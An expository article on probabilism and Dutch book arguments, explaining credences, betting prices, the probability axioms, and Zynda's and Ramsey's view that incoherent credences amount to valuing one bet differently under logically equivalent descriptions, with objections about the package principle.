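# Logical omniscience and implicit logical errors in an ideal agent's preferences

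## Degrees of belief, preferences and the laws of probability

Probabilism is the thesis in epistemology that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. One of the oldest arguments for it is that someone whose degrees of belief break those laws will value the same thing differently depending on how it is described. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey put this idea forward in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". In the 1990s, the philosopher Lyle Zynda built on it with a claim about an imagined agent who makes no logical mistakes in forming preferences. The claim is awkward because avoiding every such mistake would require a knowledge of logic that no finite thinker has.

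### Credences and fair prices

People believe some things more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it.

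The traditional way to define such exact numbers is by betting. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Anna would buy it at any price below 70 cents, sell it at any price above, and is indifferent between buying and selling at exactly 70 cents, so 70 cents is her fair price. On the betting analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces to a classic statement by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, her credence in rain is that price, 0.7. The price is fair in the sense that, given her credences, neither side has an advantage. If she buys at 70 cents, she gains 30 cents when it rains and loses 70 cents when it does not. Weighted by her credences, the gain is 0.7 × 30 = 21 cents and the loss is 0.3 × 70 = 21 cents.

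Taken literally, the analysis fails for many people. Someone who loathes the anxiety of betting may refuse a bet on a proposition she is nearly sure of. A large bet on "I will sleep well tonight" may keep the bettor awake. Some people have a buying price well below their selling price, or no price at all. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, and it is unclear what that prize was worth to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* also mentions some philosophers who hold that, when nobody can check a claim, the price of a bet on it measures confidence that the claim is true *and* that somebody will pay.

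Most of these problems come from imagining that a bet really takes place. A common solution is to ask only which price the agent regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets. A second solution replaces money with utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire. For ease of reading, the examples below use dollars and assume that the agent values each extra dollar equally and cares about nothing else in the bet.

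Ramsey thought the betting method sound at bottom but limited, and he went further back, to preferences. His procedure starts with a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose she prefers A to B. If she is indifferent between getting A on heads and B on tails, and getting B on heads and A on tails, then her credence in heads is one half. With that as a measuring rod Ramsey could put numbers on how much she values other things, and from those numbers recover the rest of her credences. If she is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is false, then

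credence in X = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u stands for utility. Say that B is worth 10 to her, C is worth 0, and she would trade the gamble for a sure thing worth 7. Her credence in X is 0.7.

An argument about preferences can be relevant to belief because, if an agent's choices reflect its credences, a fault in the credences should lead to a fault in the choices. Not everyone accepts this link. One objection imagines a Zen monk who forms beliefs about the world but has no preferences. If such a monk is possible, no argument about preferences applies to him. He may be harder to imagine than he seems, since he might still prefer truth to falsehood. Either way, the argument from logical error concerns credences that guide choice.

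### The axioms

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out the standard axioms of probability in 1933. For credences in sentences they come to this:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. The credence in a logical truth is 1.
3. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that logic rules out their both being true, then the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Philosophers call the third axiom additivity. Kolmogorov also adopted a stronger version for infinitely many propositions, but de Finetti rejected it. The finite version is enough for this argument.

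A fair die illustrates the axioms. Each of its six faces has probability 1/6. No two faces can come up together, so by additivity the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 3/6. Odd numbers and numbers below four both include 1 and 3, so adding their probabilities counts those faces twice. Subtracting the overlap gives the probability of a number that is odd or below four, which is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6.

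Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. De Finetti instead used the word for credences that no bookmaker could exploit with a set of bets sure to lose the agent money. A pair of theorems makes the two definitions nearly equivalent, and many authors now define coherence by the axioms. Probabilism is then the thesis that rational credences are coherent.

Coherence restricts how credences fit together and very little else. The axioms do not require a credence of 1/6 for each face of a die. Someone who suspects that the die is loaded can coherently give the six a credence of 1/2 and every other face 1/10. Someone can also coherently be certain of a wild claim, provided the rest of her credences fit with it. But it is incoherent to have a credence of 0.75 that the number will be even and 0.30 that it will not, however good the evidence for each figure. The two propositions are incompatible,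 so additivity would require a credence of 1.05 in "even or not even". That sentence is a logical truth, so the second axiom requires its credence to be 1.

### Logical truth, consequence and equivalence

Two of the three axioms use logical terms, which need exact definitions. Let *p* be the sentence "the number is even" and *q* the sentence "the number is below four". Each is either true or false, so there are four combinations, and a truth table has one row for each. The first column lists the faces of the die that match each combination.

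| Faces | *p* | *q* | *p* → *q* | not *p*, or *q* | ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 4, 6 | true | false | false | false | true |
| 1, 3 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 5 | false | false | true | true | true |

The arrow is the material conditional, the logician's version of "if … then". The sentence *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. It is therefore true whenever *p* is false, unlike "if" in everyday speech. Most people, asked how likely the number is to be below four *if* it is even, would look at the three even faces, see that only the 2 is below four, and answer one third. That is the correct probability of a number below four given that it is even, but the material conditional is true on the faces 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its probability for a fair die is 4/6.

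Two sentences are logically equivalent when they have the same truth value in every logically possible case. The fourth and fifth columns match in every row, so *p* → *q* and "not *p*, or *q*" are equivalent.

A logical truth is a sentence that is true in every case logic allows. Anybody can see that "*p* or not *p*" is one. The sentence in the last column, known as Peirce's law, is another, but hardly anyone would see that at a glance. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Richard Pettigrew (2020) gives the example of a first-year student who understands every symbol in Peirce's law but still has to draw up the table to find out that it is always true.

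Truth tables can establish only the simplest logical truths, those that depend on words like "and", "or" and "not". The Open Logic Project's *Semantic concepts*, a chapter of a free logic textbook, calls these tautologies. "If Bob is tall, then something is tall" is a logical truth that truth tables can't establish, because its truth depends on the word "something". "Nothing is both red and green all over" is also a necessary truth, but because of what colours are, not because of its logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists versions of the second axiom for tautologies, for logical truths and for all necessary truths. The second axiom here is the version for logical truths.

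Finally, one sentence is a logical consequence of another when logic allows no case in which the second is true and the first is false. This relation is stronger than the arrow because it requires the conditional to be true in every row. If the die lands on 5, *p* → *q* is true of that roll, but *q* is not a consequence of *p*, since the die could have landed on 4.

Coherent credences in equivalent sentences are always equal. To prove this, suppose A and B are equivalent. Then A and "not B" are incompatible, and "A or not B" is a logical truth, so the second and third axioms imply that the credences in A and in "not B" add up to 1. The credences in B and in "not B" also add up to 1, for the same reason. So A and B have the same credence. The proof doesn't depend on whether the agent has noticed that A and B are equivalent.

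### Sentences and propositions, descriptions and options

Credences are degrees of belief in propositions, so it matters when two sentences express the same proposition. "It is raining" and its German translation "Es regnet" do, for example. In the formal theory, a proposition is usually just the set of possibilities in which it is true. When a die is rolled, the proposition that the number is even is the set of faces 2, 4 and 6. On this account, any two equivalent sentences express the same proposition, and all logical truths express the set of all possibilities.

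This is simple, but it makes Pettigrew's student hard to describe. She is certain of "*p* or not *p*" and unsure of Peirce's law, so if both sentences express the same proposition, she seems to be both certain and unsure of it. Philosophers have proposed finer-grained objects of belief for such cases, such as sentences in a language of thought, or propositions paired with the guise under which a person thinks of them. Pettigrew stays neutral among these proposals and uses sentences to stand in for whatever the right objects turn out to be. This is reasonable whenever someone might give different credences to two equivalent sentences.

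Options and their descriptions stand in a similar relation. An option is something an agent can choose, along with what she gets from it in each possible case. A description is the wording under which she meets it. Imagine two tickets for one roll of the die. The first pays $1 if "even → below four" is true, and the second pays $1 if the number is not even or is below four. Both pay on 1, 2, 3 and 5 and on nothing else, so a buyer who chooses between them is choosing between two descriptions of one option. If she prices the first ticket at 33 cents and the second at 67, without seeing that the two conditions are equivalent, she has made an implicit logical error. (If she merely took the arrow for an everyday "if", she has misread the ticket, which is a different mistake.)

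Double pricing can result from ignorance of a fact rather than a failure of logic. The American civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who has never heard this may well put different prices on a bet about Carmichael and the same bet about Ture. She lacks a fact about the world that she could not learn by reasoning alone, whereas reasoning would have been enough in the case of the two tickets.

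### The ideal agent

Checking whether a sentence is a logical truth can take a lot of reasoning. A truth table doubles in length with each new sentence letter, so a sentence with twenty different letters needs more than a million rows. Theorists set such obstacles aside by imagining an ideal agent with no limits on time, memory or computing power.

Theorists assume a logically omniscient agent for much the same reason that physicists begin with a block sliding down a frictionless plane. The simple case shows the main forces clearly, and complications can be added one at a time. In epistemology, the idealization also helps to separate two kinds of fault, because if even an agent with unlimited powers would go wrong in some way, the fault cannot lie in a shortage of time or memory. The idealization distorted very little in the problems to which philosophers and scientists first applied the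 theory. When the question is whether a coin is biased and the evidence is twenty tosses, for example, anyone who understands the set-up can see how the hypotheses and possible results bear on one another. The distortion is greater in problems where these logical relations are hard to work out.

In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Lyle Zynda (1996) held that an idealized rational agent who avoided implicit logical errors in forming preferences would be coherent, but denied that coherence is an absolute requirement of rationality. Unlimited powers do not make an agent coherent by definition. If they did, the first claim, which is meant to be informative, would be empty. Would an agent who made no logical mistakes in forming preferences have credences that obey the laws of probability? If so, what follows for thinkers who do make such mistakes, often with no way of finding out?

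## Incoherence as valuing one thing differently under two descriptions

Zynda held that an ideal agent with incoherent credences must have made an implicit logical error in forming its preferences. In his Princeton dissertation, *Probability and Human Rationality* (1995), he described the error as preferring one thing to itself under two logically equivalent descriptions. Hardly anyone would do this knowingly. Zynda presented the idea as a version of a view that Ramsey had stated in two sentences.

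### Ramsey's remark

Ramsey's method of measuring credences works only if the agent's preferences are consistent, so in *Truth and Probability* Ramsey (1926) laid down laws for preferences. One is that nobody who prefers A to B also prefers B to A. Another is that an agent who prefers A to B cannot prefer B for certain to a gamble that yields A if some proposition is true and B if it is false. This is because the gamble's worst outcome is B. From his axioms and definitions, Ramsey proved that credences measured by his method obey the laws of probability.

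So a person whose credences broke the laws of probability would also have to break the laws of preference. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd. He added that a "cunning better" could make a book against this person, who would then lose whatever happened. Philosophers now call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together guarantee a loss.

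Ramsey mentioned the absurdity first and the bookmaker second. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, took this to mean that the sure loss illustrates something already wrong with the person's beliefs and is not the only ground for criticizing them. On that reading, the person's mistake is to value an option according to how it is worded.

Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency that extend formal logic from full belief to partial belief. Formal logic lets people choose their premises and restricts only what they can consistently combine with them. Similarly, a man about to draw a ball from an urn may expect a white one as strongly as he likes, as long as his other expectations are consistent with that.

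Ramsey saw that the parallel between full and partial belief is imperfect. If *p* implies *q*, consistency requires anyone who believes *p* to believe *q*, and it is also a fact about the world that if *p* is true, so is *q*. Only the requirement on the believer carries over to partial belief. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in "*p* and *q*" and 0.3 in "*p* and not *q*" must have a credence of 0.6 in *p*, but it would be nonsense to say that if each of those sentences is three-tenths true, then *p* is six-tenths true. Inconsistent full beliefs are at fault because they cannot all be true. The fault in incoherent credences is harder to state, and Ramsey looked for it in the choices they lead to.

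### One ticket at two prices

Suppose Ben thinks it more likely than not that it will rain tomorrow. Let *p* be "it will rain tomorrow" and *q* be "the match will go ahead". Ben pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if *p* is true. Someone then asks to buy a different-looking ticket from him that pays $1 if (*p* → *q*) → *p* is true. Ben finds the condition hard to understand, guesses its probability is a little under one half, and sells the ticket for 45 cents. The last three columns of the table show his gains and losses in cents.

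| *p* | *q* | *p* → *q* | (*p* → *q*) → *p* | Ticket bought for 60 | Ticket sold for 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | +40 | −55 | −15 |
| true | false | false | true | +40 | −55 | −15 |
| false | true | true | false | −60 | +45 | −15 |
| false | false | true | false | −60 | +45 | −15 |

The first and fourth columns match in every row, so the tickets pay out in the same cases. If it rains, Ben collects a dollar on one ticket and hands over a dollar on the other. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays. Either way he loses 15 cents, because he bought for 60 cents what he sold for 45. With prizes of $1,000 and prices raised in proportion, he would have lost $150.

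One direction of the equivalence, that *p* implies (*p* → *q*) → *p*, is easy to see because a conditional is true whenever its consequent is. The converse is Peirce's law, which is much harder to see.

Ben values the first ticket at 60 cents and the second at 45, so he would choose the first if offered either one free. But they are the same ticket, so he prefers a thing to itself, as Zynda described. He also breaks Ramsey's law that someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A, because A and B here are both the same ticket.

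Armendt called this flaw divided-mind inconsistency and defined it as giving one thing, at the same time, two different evaluations that both guide choice. The timing is part of the definition because people may change their minds. A trader who buys a share for 60 cents and sells it for 45 the next week, after bad news about the company, has not been inconsistent. Making two bets takes time, so a critic could suggest that Ben changed his mind between them. Armendt replied that stating two contradictory beliefs takes time as well, and the mere possibility that the speaker changed his mind halfway through hardly refutes the charge that he contradicted himself. Beliefs last from one moment to the next, and the argument is about the prices Ben would give at a single moment.

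Ben's error is implicit because he has not worked out that the two descriptions describe the same ticket. If he had seen the truth table and still insisted on both prices, the error would be explicit. Nobody misled him into this error. Titiev (1993) pointed out in *Diagnosis of Ailing Belief Systems* that the prices people consider fair can vary with the description of a bet even when every description is correct.

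Ben's error is logical because he could have found it by reasoning alone, unlike the person who priced the bets on Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture differently. The philosopher Anna Mahtani makes this distinction precise in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. On a standard definition, sentences are logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true however one interprets their non-logical words. Mahtani modelled her definition of incoherence on this one, so that an agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. Ben is incoherent in this sense because he loses 15 cents whatever sentences replace *p* and *q*. The bets on Carmichael and Ture don't meet the definition, because they could make money if "Ture" named somebody else.

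Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence*, linked Ramsey's idea to extensionality. In an extensional context, swapping one name or description for another of the same thing makes no difference. If Paris is in Europe, then so is the capital of France. Belief is different, since a child may believe that Paris is in Europe and have no idea that the capital of France is. Skyrms held that degrees of belief should still follow the bet and ignore its wording, because it follows immediately from logic that the two bets are the same. This reason applies to Ben's tickets but not to Carmichael and Ture, which seems right, because a demand for full extensionality would fault people for not knowing ordinary facts. Whether failing to notice an equivalence excuses the agent is a separate question.

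### Two tickets for one, and a dollar for 90 cents

Many incoherent credences do not involve a pair of equivalent sentences. Clara has a credence of 0.2 that a die will land on five, 0.2 that it will land on six, and 0.3 that it will land on five or six. No two of these sentences are equivalent, but additivity requires the last credence to be 0.4. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on five and a ticket on six for 20 cents each, and buys a ticket on "five or six" from her for 30 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins, and the table again gives her gains and losses in cents.

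| Die shows | "Five", bought for 20 | "Six", bought for 20 | "Five or six", sold for 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +80 | −20 | −70 | −10 |
| 6 | −20 | +80 | −70 | −10 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | −20 | −20 | +30 | −10 |

Skyrms defines a betting arrangement as a function from possible states of affairs to payoffs, so two arrangements are the same if the holder receives the same amount in every case. Separate tickets on five and six together pay a dollar on a five or a six and nothing otherwise. A single ticket on "five or six" pays the same, so it is the same arrangement. Clara values this arrangement at 30 cents when she thinks of it as one ticket and at 40 cents when she thinks of it as two, provided that she values the pair at the sum of what each ticket is worth to her on its own. Philosophers call that assumption the package principle.

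In Skyrms's own example, the mistake goes in the opposite direction. A rich bookmaker assigns a value of one ounce of gold to each of two contracts, one that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins and one that pays a pound if a horse called Molly wins. But he assigns a value of four ounces to a joint contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer with two ounces can buy both separate contracts and sell him the joint one for four. With those four ounces, she can buy two more of each and sell him two more joint contracts for eight. The contracts cancel out whichever horse wins, and her gold doubles with every round.

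In the third case, Ben has a credence of 0.9 in Peirce's law, ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p*, so he will accept 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the law is true.

| *p* | *q* | Peirce's law | Price received | Paid out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | +90 | −100 | −10 |
| true | false | true | +90 | −100 | −10 |
| false | true | true | +90 | −100 | −10 |
| false | false | true | +90 | −100 | −10 |

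A single ticket is enough for a Dutch book this time, because it pays in every row of the truth table. Armendt compared a bet on a tautology with a gift of the same amount, since either one is certain to yield that amount. Ben would surely value a gift of a dollar at a dollar, but he values the same dollar at only 90 cents when it is described as a ticket on Peirce's law.

Credences above 1 or below 0 also lead to sure losses, but they are harder to see as double valuations. With a credence of 1.1 in rain, Ben would pay $1.10 for a ticket that pays at most $1. Armendt likened this to paying an unreliable arsonist to harm us, when we might have paid for insurance. He conceded that there may be more to this mistake than inconsistency, because it also involves paying for exposure to a possible loss with no prospect of gain. This concession weakens the argument little, because the rule that credences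 lie between 0 and 1 has less content than the other axioms and mostly fixes the scale on which we measure credences.

### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The sure losses in these examples follow from the Dutch book theorem: if an agent's fair prices violate the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss to one side. The proof shows how to construct these bets for a violation of each axiom, using tickets that pay $1.

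1. Suppose the agent's price *c* for some ticket is below 0. She sells the ticket at that price, which means that she pays someone to take it. She loses the amount she paid, and another dollar if the ticket wins.
2. Suppose her price *c* for a ticket on a logical truth is not 1. If *c* is below 1, she sells the ticket and loses 1 − *c*. If *c* is above 1, she buys it and loses *c* − 1.
3. Suppose A and B are incompatible, her prices for them are *a* and *b*, and her price *d* for "A or B" is not *a* + *b*. If *d* is too low, she buys the two separate tickets and sells the joint one. The payouts cancel, and she loses *a* + *b* − *d*. If *d* is too high, the bookmaker reverses every bet and she loses *d* − *a* − *b*.

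Clara's loss comes from the third recipe: 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, or 10 cents.

R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Each bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero by her own credences, meaning that its gains and losses cancel out when weighted by how likely she thinks they are. If her credences are coherent, the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so it is also zero. This expected value is an average of the possible results, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so it would be negative if every possible result were a loss. If Clara raises her price for "five or six" to 40 cents, for example, the same three bets leave her with no gain and no loss, whatever the die shows.

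Without the converse, we could learn little about incoherence from the theorem. If coherent agents were also open to sure losses, a sure loss would not be a sign of a flaw in an agent's credences, and obeying the axioms would not protect her.

Both results depend on the exact wording of the axioms and on what counts as a sure loss, as *Dutch Book Arguments* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the second axiom covered only tautologies, an agent could obey it and still sell a ticket on "If Bob is tall, then something is tall" for 90 cents, which is bound to lose her money. Extending the axiom to all logical truths would rule out that sale, but she could still sell a 90-cent ticket on "Nothing is both red and green all over". Extending it to all necessary truths would not protect her from a bookmaker who knows an ordinary fact she doubts. For an argument about logical error,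 it is natural to count a loss as sure only if logic alone guarantees it.

The limit to finitely many bets also matters, because de Finetti's followers, who accept only finite additivity, can obey all three axioms and still face a Dutch book that uses infinitely many bets.

### Why refusing to bet is no answer

An incoherent agent can avoid all these losses by declining to bet. She may never meet a bookmaker who knows her prices and is clever enough to exploit them. Even if she did, the bookmaker might take the wrong side of the bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that swapping buyer and seller in a Dutch book guarantees the agent a gain, and he calls the result a "Czech book". If the chance of a sure loss were a reason to avoid incoherent prices, the chance of a sure gain would seem to be a reason to adopt them.

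These are good objections to the claim that incoherence costs people money, but Skyrms did not defend that claim. He thought a general theory of how to post odds would be very complicated. A bookmaker who knows his customers' habits may do best to post prices far from his own credences. If his only customer were sure to run every Dutch book in reverse, he would even profit from posting incoherent prices.

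Skyrms instead read Ramsey as claiming that the cunning bettor is a "dramatic device" and the possibility of a Dutch book is a "striking symptom of a deeper incoherence". That incoherence is the double valuation, which exists before anyone offers a bet. If Ben refuses both tickets, he keeps his 15 cents, but he still values the same ticket at both 60 cents and 45. A sure gain can be a symptom of the same incoherence. If someone bought the first ticket from Ben for 60 cents and sold him the second for 45, he would make 15 cents.

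An agent can be incoherent even if nobody is able to make a Dutch book against her. The philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara observed that a bookmaker may need to know some very complicated logical truth to exploit an agent's prices. If two descriptions are equivalent but nobody has proved it yet, no bookmaker could set out to exploit an agent who priced them differently, but she would still be giving one option two values.

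A double valuation can affect choices outside formal betting. Ramsey thought that people bet all the time without calling it that. Someone who goes to catch a train is betting that one will run, and she would stay home if she were not confident enough that it would. Someone comparing two insurance policies that describe the same cover in different words could easily make Ben's mistake, and might pay extra for the more reassuring wording.

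Armendt did not claim that consistency always comes first. If someone offered Ben a fortune to keep his two prices, he might be wise to accept. In Armendt's view, rational choice would then lead to irrational belief. The reward would give Ben a reason to be inconsistent, but it would not make his prices consistent. This reply works only if the rule against double valuation does not rest on the agent's interest in getting what he wants. So Armendt treated the rule as basic, and thought it hard to find anything more secure to support it. That is plausible when the two descriptions are as simple as "five or six" and "six or five". But Armendt offers no further argument to a reader who sees nothing wrong with pricing those differently.

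### Whose fault, and what kind

David Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agreed that the point of a Dutch book is to reveal an inconsistency, but he did not think the inconsistency was in preferences. Imagine someone who is more confident that she will have sausages tonight than that she will have sausages or pasta. Her thinking has gone wrong, but it seems odd to say that the fault is, at bottom, in her preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti could say so because they defined credences by preferences, a definition Christensen rejected. Anyone who worries about incoherence already accepts that a belief can fail to produce the other beliefs that ought to go with it. Christensen asked why it couldn't also fail to produce the preferences that ought to go with it. If it can, then a person could have incoherent credences without inconsistent preferences.

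Zynda's claim survives this objection because it is about agents whose credences do shape their preferences. In his dissertation he defined degrees of belief in terms of mathematical expectation, the rule that makes a ticket paying $1 if a proposition is true worth 60 cents to someone whose credence in it is 0.6. But Christensen was sure that something would be wrong with incoherent credences even in a mind without preferences, such as the Zen monk's, and Zynda's claim cannot explain what.

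Calling an agent's evaluations inconsistent does not by itself criticize the agent, either. Armendt located the flaw in a person's set of judgements and evaluations, "if not necessarily in the agent". The person need not be crazy, hopelessly confused or blameworthy, since the inconsistency may be small, arise in a complex situation or be outweighed by other considerations. Ben could have checked his tickets with a table of four rows, so perhaps he was a little careless, but it would be unreasonable to expect him to do the same check for a sentence with twenty different letters.

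An ideal agent would have no such difficulty, so Zynda's thesis does not imply that every incoherent person is irrational. Zynda called his position moderate probabilism. He held that probability theory is as indispensable to epistemology as logic is, but that it is not a complete theory of rational degrees of belief, just as deductive logic is not a complete theory of rational belief.

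## Whether every incoherent agent makes this error

Ben gave two prices for one ticket, so he made an implicit logical error on any account. Clara gave one price for each of three different tickets. Her case rests on two further assumptions, which are the first two steps of the argument:

1. The link between belief and price: an ideal agent's fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true equals its credence in that proposition.
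2. The package principle: a set of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth singly.
3. If an agent's credences are incoherent, some betting arrangement has two logically equivalent descriptions at which these two assumptions yield different prices.
4. So an ideal agent with incoherent credences values one arrangement differently under two equivalent descriptions.
5. An ideal agent would do this only through failing to notice that the descriptions are equivalent.
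6. So an ideal agent with incoherent credences has made an implicit logical error.

The Dutch book theorem's methods for constructing bets provide the pairs of descriptions, although Armendt conceded that credences below 0 or above 1 fit the pattern less well. Most of the dispute has been about the package principle and the link between belief and betting prices.

### When two tickets are not worth the sum of their prices

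Armendt isolated the package principle with a double equation. If V is the value that an agent gives to a bet, additivity requires that

V("five") + V("six") = V("five" and "six" together) = V("five or six").

The right-hand equality is justified because the pair of tickets pays exactly what the single ticket pays. The left-hand equality is the package principle. Frederic Schick objected in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) that consistency does not require it, and Patrick Maher made a similar objection in *Betting on Theories* (1993). Goods together are often worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a second umbrella adds little value if you already have one.

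Clara therefore has a defence. She can value a ticket on five at 20 cents, a ticket on six at 20 cents, and the two together at 30 cents, which is also her price for the ticket on "five or six". If the bookmaker shows her all three of his bets at once, she sees that they lose her 10 cents and turns them down. Her credences are still incoherent, but she does not give any arrangement two different values.

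Armendt described a situation in which almost anybody would do the same. The bus home costs $1, a traveller has $2, and she would rather take a taxi, which costs $6. She is willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, because she will still have her bus fare if she loses. She would accept the same bet on five. But she refuses to make both bets, because if both lost, as they would four times in six with a fair die, she would have to walk home.

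Armendt thinks this example shows only that dollars are a poor measure of what the traveller cares about. Losing her second dollar is much worse for her than losing her first. If the prizes and stakes were amounts of value that already included the taxi, the bus and the walk, the example would no longer work.

One objection is that the risk of two losses together is worse than the sum of the two risks. Armendt replied that this objection should have been raised earlier, about single bets, because doubling the stake on one bet also doubles the possible loss. If losses weigh more heavily as they accumulate, someone who would risk $1 to win $6 on a five might refuse to risk $2 to win $12. She would then have no single betting rate that could measure her credence. Armendt thought that how strongly a person believes a storm is coming should not depend on whether she might lose her sailboat or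 merely have to carry an umbrella. He admitted that he could not prove this from neutral assumptions.

The reply from stakes covers only agents who, like Clara, value a pair of tickets at less than the sum of their separate values. Skyrms's rich bookmaker valued a joint contract at more than the two separate ones, and a fear of accumulated losses cannot explain that. Armendt conceded that none of his assumptions ruled out such a valuation, but he thought plausible examples were harder to find. His own example was a person who pays more for one broad insurance policy than she would for two narrower ones.

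Daniel Ellsberg had published a better example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone might pay 67 cents for a ticket on "black or yellow", because she knows its chance is two thirds, but only 25 cents each for tickets on black and on yellow, because she doesn't know how the 60 balls divide. Many people's choices fit this pattern. They seem to be reacting to how little they know about the urn rather than to the size of the stakes.

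In Hájek's example, the bets interfere with each other in a different way. A man is confident that his partner is happy, and would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if so. He would also pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an election result. But his partner hates him betting on politics and always finds out. If he pays $1.50 for both tickets, the one on his partner's happiness is sure to lose, so the pair is worth 60 cents at most.

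In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen imagined a "simple agent" to avoid complications like these. This agent values only money, and values each extra dollar equally. He does not mind walking home, so the bus-fare example cannot arise. The assumption does not remove the unhappy-partner example, because even a man who cares only about money would lose his 90 cents. We can avoid that example by asking him what prices he thinks fair without selling him any tickets, since his partner objects only to the betting.

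### A simple agent who breaks additivity

A simple agent can still reject the package principle, because valuing each extra dollar equally determines the value of a guaranteed sum of money but not of an uncertain one. In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler published a theory, now called Choquet expected utility, that allows an agent with non-additive credences to value every bet consistently. The agent starts with the smallest amount the bet could pay. For each larger possible payoff, she adds the increase over the previous payoff, multiplied by her credence that she will receive at least the larger amount. Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026) uses a version of this rule that also includes the agent's attitude to risk.

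Suppose Clara follows Schmeidler's rule. She has credences of 0.2 in five, 0.2 in six and 0.3 in "five or six". She also has a credence of 0.8 that the die will not land on five, 0.8 that it will not land on six, and 0.7 that it will land on neither. A pair of tickets on five and six pays either nothing or a dollar, and her credence that it will pay a dollar is 0.3, so she values the pair at 30 cents, the same as the single ticket on "five or six". If she already holds the ticket on five, she will pay only 10 cents for the ticket on six. The bookmaker's three bets together lose her 10 cents on every face, so she values them at minus 10 cents and declines.

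The rule depends only on what Clara receives on each face of the die, so it cannot give one arrangement two values. Doubling every payoff doubles the value, so she also passes Armendt's test about stakes. She is a simple agent with incoherent credences who makes no implicit logical error.

Her preferences have another fault that a defender of the argument could point to. The table shows, in cents, what four bets pay on each face and how much she values them.

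| Bet | Five | Six | One to four | Clara's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 25 | 17.5 |
| A with a dollar added on six | 100 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| B with a dollar added on six | 0 | 100 | 25 | 35 |

The last value is the sum of 20 cents, from Clara's 0.8 credence that she will receive at least 25 cents, and 15 cents, from her 0.2 credence that she will receive a further 75 cents. She prefers A to B. But when both bets pay an extra dollar on the same face, she prefers B to A.

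The statistician Leonard Savage ruled out such reversals with his sure-thing principle, which requires a preference between two options to depend only on the cases in which they differ. Many people find the principle compelling. But Clara knows what all four bets pay and has not overlooked any logical equivalence, so if her preferences are irrational, the reason is not the one Zynda gave. People who are wary of Ellsberg's urn break the same principle, and many of them stand by their choices when someone explains this to them.

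Skyrms pointed out that a critic of the package principle must also question ordinary utility theory, in which the values of bets always add up. Armendt agreed, but warned that theorists may have chosen some axioms of preference because they make values add up. Richard Jeffrey, who developed one of the leading theories, admitted that his impartiality axiom was "there because we need it". A critic who doubts that values add up is unlikely to accept an axiom for that reason.

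### What remains without the package principle

Most of the argument works without the package principle, because many incoherent credences lead to mistakes about single tickets. The argument still supports the axiom about logical truths, because Ben prices a ticket on Peirce's law at 90 cents when it is as good as a dollar. It also still supports the rule that equivalent sentences have equal credences, because he prices two tickets at 60 and 45 cents when they are worth the same. A price below 0 is also a mistake about a single ticket, since the holder cannot lose by having it.

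Cases where one proposition follows from another are almost as easy to deal with. A 2019 post on the blog M-Phi, *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. A ticket on "astrophysicist" pays whenever a ticket on both does, and may also pay when that ticket does not, yet Joachim values it less. He therefore prefers an option that can never turn out better and may turn out worse, though he has not given one thing two different values.

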